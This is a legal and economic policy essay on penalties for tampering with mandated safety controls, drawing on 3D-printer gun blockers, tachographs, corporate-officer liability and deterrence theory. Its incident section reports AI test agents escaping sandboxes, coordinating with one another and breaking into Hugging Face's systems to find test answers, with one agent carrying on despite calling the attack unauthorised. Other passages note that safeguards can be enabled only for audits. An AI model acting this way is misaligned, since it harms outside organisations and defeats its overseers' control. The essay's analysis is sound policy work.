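The duty may never begin. From July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM International, a standards organisation, has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has up to two years to write its own rules, and the duty starts a year after that. The committee received information suggesting that ASTM would publish in 2028. If it did, and the department took the full two years, the duty would begin in 2031. If ASTM hasn't published by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

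New York also legislated on 3D printers in 2026. The plan Governor Kathy Hochul announced in January would have required printer manufacturers to block the printing of guns, and proposed criminal penalties for making the guns and for sharing the design files without a licence. Under that plan, an owner who disabled a blocker would have faced penalties mainly for what they then printed.

Nobody appears to have been punished for defeating a blocker in either state.

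### The objections to gun blockers

Opponents in California mainly objected that the software wasn't feasible. A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told the committee that it would mistake film props, toys and simple shapes for gun parts, while people determined to make guns would evade it with little skill. The committee's staff couldn't find any existing performance standard for such software and expected it both to flag harmless objects and to miss gun parts.

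The California Police Chiefs Association, which supported the bill, reasonably argued that it is better to stop a gun from being made than to look for its maker after a crime. The bill's author, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, cited a 1,000% rise in recoveries of 3D-printed guns between 2020 and 2024. But the committee noted that California police recovered 23% fewer untraceable home-made guns of all kinds in 2023 than in 2021, so the wider problem was already shrinking.

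Making the duty depend on a published standard largely meets the feasibility objection. If nobody can show that blocking works, the law requires nothing.

Many printers run open-source firmware, which anyone can inspect, change and replace, so the manufacturer can't guarantee that a blocker will stay in place. 3D Printing Industry's *California Bill Targeting 3D Printed Firearms Passes Assembly* reports that the electronics company Adafruit warned about the bill's effects on open-source firmware and offline printers. EFF called the blocker "censorware" and said that stopping owners from modifying their machines would tie them to one manufacturer. Opponents also feared surveillance, because a printer is too simple to do the scanning itself and would probably have to send every design to a company's servers.

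Removing the criminal offense from AB 2047 helped printer owners more than manufacturers. Someone who installs different firmware at home doesn't violate the bill, but once the duty begins, a company can't sell a printer without a blocker, even if customers could remove the blocker in an afternoon. Developers of open-weight models face a similar problem under California's rules on content marks.

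California probably didn't lose much by dropping the tampering offence. Printing a gun without a manufacturer's licence is already a crime there, as is knowingly helping someone else make one illegally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) also lists a civil rule against *recklessly* helping, which might cover a person who distributes software for removing blockers. The offence would mainly have caught people who had disabled the blocker but hadn't yet printed anything, and prosecutors would have struggled to prove what those people intended. A tampering offence matters more when the harmful result isn't itself a crime, as with many uses of unlabelled AI content.

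The final law also protects people from civil liability for sharing gun designs, if they do so solely to develop or test blocking technology.

### Lorry drivers' hours

European law takes a different approach to tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers spend driving and resting. Tired drivers are dangerous, but both drivers and their employers can make money by hiding extra driving hours.

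The EU's 2014 tachograph regulation forbids anyone to falsify, conceal, suppress or destroy the recorded data. It also bans carrying a device in the vehicle that could be used for this, so an inspector who finds one doesn't have to prove that the driver switched it on. Member states must prohibit producing, advertising or selling such devices. A haulage company is liable for its drivers' breaches, although a country may excuse companies that organised the work properly.

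Each country sets its own penalties. In France, tampering with a tachograph can bring a year in prison and a €30,000 fine, and the lorry stays off the road until the tachograph is repaired. A haulier with a delivery to make may feel the loss of the lorry sooner than the fine.

The company can also lose the right to operate. A 2009 EU regulation requires road hauliers to have "good repute" to hold a licence, and its list of the most serious infringements includes using a fraudulent device to alter tachograph records, or having one in the vehicle. If a company or its transport manager is penalised for one of these, the authorities in the company's home country must review the case, even if another member state imposed the penalty. Unless they find that taking away its good repute would be disproportionate, the company's licence is suspended or withdrawn, and the manager can't run transport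 operations for any company until rehabilitated, which takes at least a year.

The proportionality test allows authorities to be lenient, so a single device in one cab won't necessarily close a large firm. They must give reasons for any leniency.

Drivers and hauliers are the easiest to punish under this system, because inspectors stop the lorry with the evidence still in it. A seller of manipulation devices may be in another country, and whoever fitted the device may be hard to identify. However, workshops that install and calibrate tachographs need official approval and can lose it if they break the rules.

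A haulier needs a licence to trade, so authorities can penalise it through that licence without having to collect a fine. An American pickup owner who strips the exhaust has no comparable licence to lose, which may be the most important difference between the two systems. Developers in the United States and the EU generally don't need a licence to offer an AI model. The closest equivalent for AI is the export denial order, which can cut a data centre off from American chips.

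## Who should be liable, and who should be exempt?

Penalties are easiest to justify for people who deliberately disable a required control and for companies that fail to keep one working. They are much harder to justify for people who didn't know the control existed. Toolmakers, model hosts and executives fall somewhere between. Lawmakers have barely begun to decide what should happen when an AI system gets past its own control without anyone telling it to.

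### From the developer to the user

The developer designs the control, so it can usually do the most to make tampering difficult, and it can normally afford a penalty. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says frontier labs are often in the best position to bear the main responsibility, though companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

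A developer can't control a copy of its model on somebody else's computer. If it owed a penalty every time a stranger stripped the controls from a downloaded copy, it would probably stop publishing models. It seems fairer to penalise a developer for controls that were too weak from the start than for a stranger's removal of reasonable ones.

Even then, courts have to decide how much care is enough. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful. Injured people would have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while the industry has few settled safety practices.

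A business customer, such as a bank that runs an AI product, often decides whether a control stays on, and it may save money by turning off a slow one. That is a good reason to penalise it for controls it turns off, but not for controls that were already broken when it received them, because it usually can't inspect the supplier's software.

Whoever modifies a model is most directly responsible for weakening its safeguards, but many modifiers mean no harm. A company might retrain a model on medical vocabulary and weaken its safeguards without noticing, so a penalty should apply only if the modifier knew the change would weaken them.

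Civil liability can be stricter. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require injured people to prove negligence. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then markets it counts as its manufacturer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists this directive as the main source of liability for businesses that deploy models with their safeguards removed. The directive could apply to the reseller in the hypothetical case if the modified model hurt a customer. But it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, so it would do little about a missing content mark.

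Punishing toolmakers is efficient because one tool can serve thousands of people. The main objection is that researchers may need the same tool. American toolmakers can also argue that publishing code is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for decrypting DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A ban on tools for defeating AI controls might survive on the same reasoning, especially if it covered only tools made mainly for that purpose.

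A penalty for keeping a model online after a credible complaint is easier to defend than one for unknowingly hosting a model stripped of its safeguards. Hosting sites are few and can cut off such a model's distribution, which is a reason to make them liable. But Gomes reports that Hugging Face alone had more than two million public models by 2025. No site could check all of them for missing safeguards, so a penalty for unknowing hosting would mostly encourage sites to delete anything doubtful.

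Individual users are the right people to punish when they get past a control for a criminal purpose, because they know best why they did it. Otherwise, there are too many of them, and most do too little harm, for prosecution to be worthwhile. They may not even know what they have done. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. A criminal charge would be harsh if he didn't know how the agent would get him in, but he could reasonably be asked to compensate the person who lost a place.

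### The executive who didn't know

The usual argument for punishing a company's executives is that the company can treat a fine as a business cost. Under the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of a company's offence without taking part in it or knowing about it.

The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse in 1971, after the government had warned Park about a warehouse in Philadelphia. When the inspectors returned in 1972, they found improvements but also more contaminated food. The company pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted.

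A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. It held that prosecutors must show that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. If the officer produces evidence that he was powerless to prevent the violation, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

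The doctrine would suit AI controls that lapse through neglect. A chief executive might never order anyone to turn off a safeguard, but does decide how many people maintain it and how much time they have before a launch. The doctrine also removes the advantage executives gain by not asking questions.

Holding executives liable without proof that they knew of a violation punishes people who may have done nothing blameworthy. This matters little when the fine is $250, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. They hadn't known their eggs were contaminated, although the judges in the majority thought they had at least been careless. AI safeguards also fail in ways that even a diligent executive might not foresee. A fine or a ban from managing AI companies seems reasonable without proof of knowledge, but prison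 doesn't.

Courts have applied the doctrine mainly to public welfare laws such as the food and drug statute, and Congress wrote it into the criminal part of the Clean Air Act. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no criminal offence, so the doctrine would not apply.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI models got past their controls without any person telling them to. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, and it gave a fuller account in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

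OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access and with fewer safeguards than its public products. The models got online anyway. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then entered Hugging Face's, looking for the answers to the test. An internal research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part.

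OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent getting unauthorised internet access during training. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the company opened a security incident, fixed several problems and resumed the tests. The people handling the incident didn't realise that agents had been communicating with one another and getting online. By 8 July the agents were online again.

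Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and investigators made the connection the next day.

OpenAI blames the intrusion partly on tasks that seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents already had a correct answer but kept going because they had wrongly concluded that the grading program would also check how they found it. The intrusion didn't improve their scores.

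The agents' written reasoning is unusual legal evidence. One agent called attacking Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Others saw what was happening and declined to take part. OpenAI describes the episode as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

But people did decide which safeguards to use. OpenAI had a system that monitors models' reasoning but hadn't turned it on for these tests. OpenAI calculates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) explains that Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left test environments connected to the internet, and that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions.

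### Who answers for what the AI did

The models themselves can't be held liable. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) found that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the question treats AI systems as objects, without rights or duties. Any sanction for what happened in July would have to fall on OpenAI or its staff.

A criminal case would be difficult because OpenAI intended to run a test, not to break in. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign government would probably count as a crime under the CFAA, the main anti-hacking law. In that case, though, the government would have intended to break in.

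Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, suggest a way around this. One CFAA offence requires only that the defendant caused damage recklessly, and a company might be reckless if it turns off safeguards while leaving a capable model some connection to the outside. They rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread much further than he intended.

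But recklessness is enough only for the damage element, so prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional. Robert Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI's staff seem to have had no plan to enter Hugging Face's. The lawyers acknowledge that no court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

Negligence is a more promising basis for a civil claim. American courts often use a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which it is careless to skip a precaution if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose, hypothetically, that monitoring the tests would have cost $100,000 and that there was a 1% chance of a $50 million breach. *PL* would then be $500,000, five times *B*, so leaving the monitoring off would have been careless. OpenAI's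 statement that it already had an effective monitor would help a plaintiff show that *B* was small, and the warning in May would help show that *P* was not small.

Nobody has announced a lawsuit over the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company wouldn't take legal action for now, but that lawmakers need to think about the legal framework for this risk, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

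A simpler rule would treat whatever an AI system does as the act of whoever runs it. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online essay, proposes this for both criminal and civil cases. If an offence requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had that intent. OpenAI would be treated as if the company itself had hacked Hugging Face.

Holding companies criminally liable for what their software does would extend existing law. Since *New York Central Railroad v. United States* (1909), American companies have been criminally liable for many crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, and it would be odd if a company could escape liability by replacing the employee with software. But the essay would apply the same rule to a private person who runs a downloaded model at home. Courts don't normally convict an individual of a crime that someone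 else planned without their knowledge, and it would be unfair to convict a student because their software did something that neither the student nor the software's developer expected.

The Kill Switch Act is narrower because it would penalise operators for how they respond to an incident, not for the incident itself. Its exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" is sensible. Testers try to find out whether a model will evade its monitors, and companies would have a reason to test less if every evasion they found were a reportable incident.

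Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* points out that the posted text is dated 13 July, three days before the public knew of the Hugging Face intrusion, so the drafters can't have had it in mind. The government could still argue that the exclusion for red-teaming doesn't cover the incident. The U.S. House of Representatives version defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and a test that has spread to another company's servers is no longer in one. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define or require to be controlled. Sponsors could fix this by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

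### Legal duties for the AI system itself

Some scholars would impose duties on the AI system as well as on people. O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which would have duties but no rights. They argue that the law already separates the two, because young children have rights but few duties. An agent that can work out whether an action is illegal, and change course, can have a duty. We don't blame a knife for a stabbing, but if it could tell that someone was about to commit murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

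Criminal law is hard to apply to a machine because most crimes require a mental state. O'Keefe et al. reply that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to bring something about, which a machine could have without having feelings. They also think courts should attribute mental states in whichever way best protects people, without settling what the machine is really like. The July records make this more plausible than it would have seemed a year earlier. An agent that writes that an attack is arguably unauthorised and then carries it out leaves better evidence of something like knowledge than most human defendants do.

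A legal duty needs consequences, but software can't be imprisoned and has no money of its own to pay a fine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls legal personhood for AI "possible but problematic" because personhood depends on being able to enforce meaningful consequences for breaching obligations. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that ordinary incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very quickly and make decisions people can't interpret.

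*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists disabling or deregistering an agent, banning it from certain activities, confiscating its assets, and altering or destroying it as other possible sanctions, but warns that they would be hard to design. OpenAI did something similar when it deactivated and encrypted the research model after the break-in, but that was a precaution, and it is hard to say whether it would deter other models.

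*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that sanctions could deter AI agents, whether or not they are conscious, because a competent agent will avoid breaking the law if doing so makes its goals harder to achieve. But the sanction has to fall on the right agent, and agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. In the Hugging Face intrusion, it would have been very hard to identify the right agents, because many agents with different tasks shared discoveries and took on one another's goals, while others refused to help.

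One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company run by AI agents and owned by humans. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An agent would need a digital certificate to act for it, so every official act would be traceable to a human owner. The agents in charge would have an incentive to obey the law because a judgment would take away resources they need.

This might work for contracts and purchases, but it is less convincing for tampering. An act without the certificate legally isn't the A-corp's act, and an agent breaking out of a sandbox has no reason to sign for it. Requiring a human owner is still valuable. *Law at the Speed of AI* recounts that the law professor Lynn LoPucki warned in 2018 that algorithms could use ordinary legal entities to operate beyond the effective reach of regulators.

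In practice, the proposal to treat AI agents as legal actors also relies on people. O'Keefe et al. want developers and users to be obliged to make sure their agents follow the law, and say that giving agents duties shouldn't excuse anyone. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that nobody can write legality into a modern AI system like conventional code, because the system's behaviour doesn't reduce to fixed rules. If that is right, a law could require developers to train and test for lawful behaviour, but it couldn't sensibly require them to guarantee it.

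### Two ways to write a tampering offence

*The Autonomous Systems Tampering Act* (2026) is an extremely harsh draft law self-published by Kavanagh Industries, a small Michigan company. It has no sponsor in Congress, would implement a constitutional amendment that the company also wrote, and depends on a federal certification agency that doesn't exist. It is useful mainly because it shows what happens when a drafter tries to leave no gaps.

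The draft would punish anyone who alters, bypasses or removes a certified safety control on an autonomous machine. Negligent tampering that hurts nobody could bring five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. Knowing tampering would bring five to 15 years, and tampering that causes a death at least 25, whatever the person's state of mind. Convicted companies would be fined at least $50 million each. The company argues that ordinary fines only put a price on misconduct, and that a research exemption always expands until the rule has no effect.

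Executives who approved tampering, or knew of it and didn't stop it, would be sentenced one level higher than other people. An executive who knew could therefore get 10 to 20 years even if nobody was hurt. The draft is narrower than *Park* in one respect, because an executive who failed to prevent tampering must have actually known about it.

The opposite approach is to punish only people with a harmful purpose. California dropped an offence of this kind, limited to people who meant to make guns, from its 3D printer bill. The two approaches would have very different results for ordinary people.

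A security tester who disables a robot's emergency stop to see what happens would commit a serious felony under the Michigan draft. Kavanagh Industries says in its commentary that researchers could still test machines in isolated laboratories, provided the machines aren't in operation and couldn't be. But a judge would apply the statute rather than the commentary. The statute refuses any exemption for research "however characterized", and nearly every working robot in a laboratory could be in operation. The tester would not be liable if the offence required a harmful purpose.

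A repairer who removes a worn sensor to fit a new one would violate the Michigan draft, which prohibits removing safety hardware and has no exception for maintenance. An offence that required a harmful purpose would protect that repairer, but also one who carelessly left the sensor disconnected for a year. The Clean Air Act handles this better by allowing people to remove an emissions control to repair or replace it, or temporarily while they repair something else, as long as the control works properly afterwards.

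The Michigan draft probably would not apply to a hobbyist who fine-tunes an open-weight chat model until it stops refusing requests, because it covers only machines that act in the physical world. If the model controlled a certified household robot, the draft could apply, and the hobbyist would face 15 to 30 years in prison if the robot seriously injured someone. An offence that required a harmful purpose would not cover the hobbyist, but it also would not cover someone who removed the controls from a dangerous model and published it without caring how people used it.

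The main problem with requiring a harmful purpose is that most people who tamper with controls have ordinary motives. The owners of the half a million pickups stripped of emissions controls mostly wanted more power or cheaper maintenance, and the reseller in the hypothetical case wants to make a sale. If the offence instead required knowing that the law mandates the control, with exceptions for testing and repair, it would cover the reseller but not the tester or the repairer. The hobbyist would be liable only if the law required people to keep safeguards on models they modify themselves, and none of the main AI laws does.

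### Safe harbours for testers

Security researchers in the United States already have some protection. Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to make such systems safer. Someone who finds flaws to extort money doesn't qualify.

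The policy isn't a legal defence, and the department can change it. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice, since those may not count as security flaws. It covers only the CFAA, so it wouldn't apply to a new tampering offence unless the department extended it. There is similar uncertainty in copyright law because the Copyright Office declined in 2024 to recommend an exemption for AI research.

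Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for security research, so a researcher needs the owner's consent or has to hope that prosecutors decide that prosecution isn't in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating a statutory defence. That month Portugal exempted researchers who look only for existing flaws, do no more than necessary to find them, and report them promptly.

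AI auditors need broader protection, because a company can cut off their access as well as sue them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a safe harbour that would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. Testers would have to follow published rules, disclose problems responsibly, and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. If a dispute arose, they would have to show they had met these conditions. AI companies could promise much of this protection in their own terms without waiting for a statute.

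The paper also warns that exemptions can protect too many people. Suppose an auditor approves a shutdown capability that later fails. If one rule excuses the auditor for acting in good faith and another excuses the developer for having passed an audit, nobody pays the people who were hurt. But an auditor's fee is tiny compared with the damage a powerful model could do, and auditors who bear too much of the risk may refuse to examine the most dangerous systems.

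A safe harbour should allow a company to lower a model's safeguards for a genuine test without committing a tampering offence. But the July incident also suggests that it shouldn't excuse the company from compensating outsiders if the test's effects spread beyond the test environment.

### Does restricting open models make people safer?

Penalties for modifying open-weight models could backfire. Gomes argues that restricting access to these models without offering a supervised alternative would push people towards informal copies, foreign cloud services and developers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, while much of the risk would remain. Countries without the computers to train their own models would also become more dependent on a few foreign companies. Similarly, a law that threatened hobbyists with prison for retraining a model would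 give them a reason to stop sharing their work openly.

The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. Gomes cites the smuggling of AI chips and a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that people ignore bans, but those employees were mostly breaking an office rule. It isn't clear that people would take the same trouble to obtain a model stripped of its controls if they risked prosecution.

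The reply is that safeguards on open-weight models are too easy to remove. According to research that Gomes cites, removing them can take minutes and cost less than a dollar, and current protections against tampering are inadequate. He answers that researchers have also removed a closed model's safeguards through the developer's paid retraining service. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can monitor that service, block a customer and repair the model, while nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

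Gomes would rather put controls in the chips, which could record what people train and limit unverified work. These might help with the largest models, but he notes that people now run capable models on ordinary consumer hardware, where chip controls would be hardest to introduce. For those models, penalties would have to focus on people who sell versions with the safeguards removed or use them to hurt someone, because the police have no practical way to find everyone who has altered a model at home.

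## How large must a penalty be, and how would tampering be found?

A penalty deters a company only if the company expects the offence to cost more than it earns. The expected cost depends on the chance of having to pay as well as the amount, so even a huge fine may achieve little if nobody can tell that a control has been disabled.

### The basic condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay the economist first published in 1968, treats breaking the law as a risky choice like any other. Suppose a company would gain *g* by switching off a required control, and there is a probability *p* that the authorities will make it pay a penalty *F*. It ends up with *g* − *F* if they do and *g* if they don't, so on average it gets

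*p*(*g* − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*g* = *g* − *pF*

Suppose a company gains *g* by disabling or evading a required control, gains nothing extra by obeying, and is punished with probability *p* at a total cost of *F*. The offence has no expected profit if *pF* ≥ *g*, so *p* must be at least *g*/*F*. *F* has to include everything the punishment costs the company, such as any profits it must hand back.

In a hypothetical example, a firm gains $10 million by switching off a control for 30 days, perhaps because the control slows its service. The table shows how likely punishment would have to be to deter the firm under four penalties from AI laws and bills, assuming it pays the maximum whenever it is punished.

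| Penalty | Maximum for 30 days | Lowest chance of punishment that deters |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million a day (Kill Switch Act, emergency provisions) | $600 million | 1 in 60 |
| $2 million a day (Kill Switch Act, ordinary violations) | $60 million | 1 in 6 |
| 3% of turnover (EU), for a firm with turnover of $1 billion | $30 million | 1 in 3 |
| $5,000 a day (California, content marks) | $150,000 | Certainty isn't enough |

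Under the California penalty, the firm would keep $9.85 million even if it were certain to be punished. If each unmarked image counted as a separate $5,000 violation, 2,000 images would cancel the gain with certain punishment, and 20,000 would cancel it with a one-in-ten chance of punishment. The Act counts each day as a separate violation, but it's unclear whether a court would also count each image.

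A fine based on turnover doesn't grow while the violation continues. If the firm left its control off for 90 days, it would gain $30 million and the maximum fine would still be $30 million, so the fine would deter it only if punishment were certain. Under a daily penalty, the maximum fine rises with the gain.

Regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty. Volkswagen's civil settlement came to less than 7% of what the law allowed. If the firm in the example paid 7% of $60 million, it would lose $4.2 million and still profit from the violation. *Profiting from Pollution*, a study of Clean Air Act enforcement, estimates that the EPA's penalties needed to be four times larger to remove what companies gained by breaking the law. Raising the legal maximum wouldn't have fixed this, because in every case where the violation was profitable, the agency already had the power to impose a larger penalty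 and its own policies called for one.

Becker wanted to minimise the total cost to society of the harm, the policing and the punishment, a broader aim than making offences unprofitable. He accepted that preventing some offences costs more than the damage they do. In the simplest version of his model, where every offender is caught, the right fine equals the harm plus the cost of catching the offender. For a powerful AI model, that fine could be far more than the company's gain. If switching off a safeguard created a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $100 million, ten times what the firm in the example gained. So *g*/*F* gives the minimum needed to deter the firm, and there may be good reasons to go well above it.

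### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the offender can pay. A start-up with $3 million in assets can't lose more than $3 million, so no fine will outweigh a $10 million gain. Nor will a fine deter a reseller who works through a company with an empty bank account. Prison or a ban from the business might deter these people, but Becker points out that prison is expensive for everyone else, whereas a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the public. That's a reason to use fines for large companies and keep prison for people whom fines can't reach or who do something especially dangerous.

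It also treats a company as one person, but the manager who turns off a slow safeguard may get a bonus for the faster launch and leave before the shareholders pay the fine. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) analyses how corporate governance and law enforcement affect each other. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *When “Good” Corporate Governance Creates Incentives for Bad Behavior*, the paper finds that offering lower fines to companies that report themselves early can make misconduct more profitable and increase the harm.

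Suppose the invented firm would gain $10 million by switching the control off, and faces a one in five chance of a $60 million penalty. The expected penalty is $12 million, so the firm leaves the control on. But if the regulator offers a 90% discount to anyone who confesses, the firm can switch the control off, confess and pay only $6 million. A 50% discount would be safe here, because the firm would pay $30 million. Export control authorities already reduce penalties for disclosure, and the Kill Switch Act would too. In both cases the authorities decide the size of the reduction, and they should make sure the reduced penalty still exceeds the gain.

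Very harsh penalties can also lower the chance of punishment because, as Becker noticed, judges and juries may refuse to convict if the sentence seems excessive. There is good historical evidence for this. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, studied trials from 1772 to 1871 at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. In that period, Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another, and the American Revolution temporarily stopped Britain from transporting convicts overseas. Juries became more likely to convict once punishments were milder, and the effect was large and permanent.

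Hjalmarsson told the American Economic Association that police, prosecutors and judges may be just as reluctant to carry out a law they think too harsh. In the formula, *p* then falls as *F* rises. If doubling a sentence makes a conviction less than half as likely, the expected punishment goes down. A jury might well sympathize with an engineer facing 20 years in prison for turning off a monitor that never mattered. Similarly, a government might hesitate to dissolve a company that hospitals and banks depend on, and the company would know that.

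### Catching more offenders or punishing them harder

In the formula, doubling the chance of being caught (*p*) has the same effect as doubling the fine (*F*). But catching people is expensive, and raising the legal fine costs almost nothing. Becker pointed out that if offenders cared only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy would therefore be to catch almost nobody and punish the few who are caught very severely. He also showed that people who like risk respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, and that people who dislike risk do the opposite.

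The evidence on ordinary crime mostly favours catching offenders over punishing them more harshly. Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews this research and finds little sign that lengthening already long sentences prevents much crime. In Florida, offending barely fell when young people turned 18 and faced the much harsher adult courts. California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, was followed by about 20% fewer arrests in that group, but the prison costs probably far exceeded the benefits.

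Police presence had clearer effects. During terrorism alerts, the number of police in the centre of Washington, D.C., seems to have risen by about 50%, and crime there fell. In Minneapolis, researchers randomly chose some high-crime spots to get twice as many patrols as others, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

Tyler (2024) also ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second, and its severity last. Nagin is less sure about speed, which is hard to measure. A company always benefits from paying a fine later.

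Curl and Rozenshtein apply this research to AI and suggest that governments may get more from investing in monitoring than from raising penalties. They also think well-publicised cases may matter more for the impression they make on others than for their effect on the defendant. This is plausible, but much of the evidence concerns street crime, and tampering with software happens out of sight, which makes it more like fraud than robbery. Nagin gives the example of Denmark, where robberies rose sharply but fraud was much less affected after the German occupiers arrested the entire police force in 1944.

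Nagin adds that the evidence is almost entirely about the chance of arrest, so it doesn't show that a higher chance of conviction, or of prison after arrest, would have the same effect. He also notes that getting caught must have some unpleasant consequence. In one randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even a short stay. A regulator that finds every violation but only sends letters is therefore unlikely to deter many violations.

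Research on companies is weaker. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, collected 265 eligible studies of corporate lawbreaking but could calculate an average effect for only 19 of 40 categories. Punitive sanctions tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and less rigorous studies were more likely to find that enforcement worked. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, an essay on a later meta-analysis, is more encouraging. It identifies more frequent inspections as particularly important and reports that combining different kinds of enforcement also works.

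The closest evidence on tampering comes from air pollution. Some American monitors take readings only once every six days, on a published schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to show that the air in monitored areas was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off, because polluters temporarily cut back on monitoring days. The penalties were the same on both kinds of day, so the difference came from the chance of detection. Anyone who can predict an AI audit could likewise turn on a required safeguard only for the audit.

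### What would show that someone had tampered

Nagin points out that the chance of punishment is the product of several other chances. Suppose a regulator has a one-in-two chance of noticing that the firm's control was off, a two-in-three chance of proving it once noticed, and a one-in-two chance of then collecting the full penalty. The chance of punishment is then one in six, which is only just enough to deter the firm at $2 million a day. Better evidence can improve the first two chances.

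**Device attestation** gives a regulator evidence that a control is present. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software being loaded, signs it with the key and sends it to a verifier, which could be the regulator or the chip maker. The verifier compares it with the fingerprint of the approved software and keeps the report, so a suspect can't delete it. Changing even one line of the software changes the fingerprint, so a match is good evidence that the control was there when the machine started. But a match doesn't show what the operator did later, or whether the operator has other machines that never report.

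Nvidia's H100 chip already has the necessary key and can produce signed reports, according to Ansari, and cloud companies use this kind of technology to protect their customers. In April 2026, though, Ansari judged that attestation able to withstand a determined government still needed research. The existing system didn't yet cover jobs that ran on several chips, and training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in similar security features on ordinary processors, so a defendant could argue that a report was unreliable.

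A failed check isn't proof of tampering either. Suppose 10,000 chips must confirm their location each month. Ten have had the check disabled, and 1% of the others fail in any month because of a network fault. The regulator would see about 110 failures, only 9% of them from tampering. That's enough to justify a phone call but far too little for a penalty. If the regulator waits for three failures in a row and the faults are independent, almost no working chips should be flagged. In practice the faults aren't independent, since chips in a building with a bad connection will fail every month, so someone would still have to inspect the chips.

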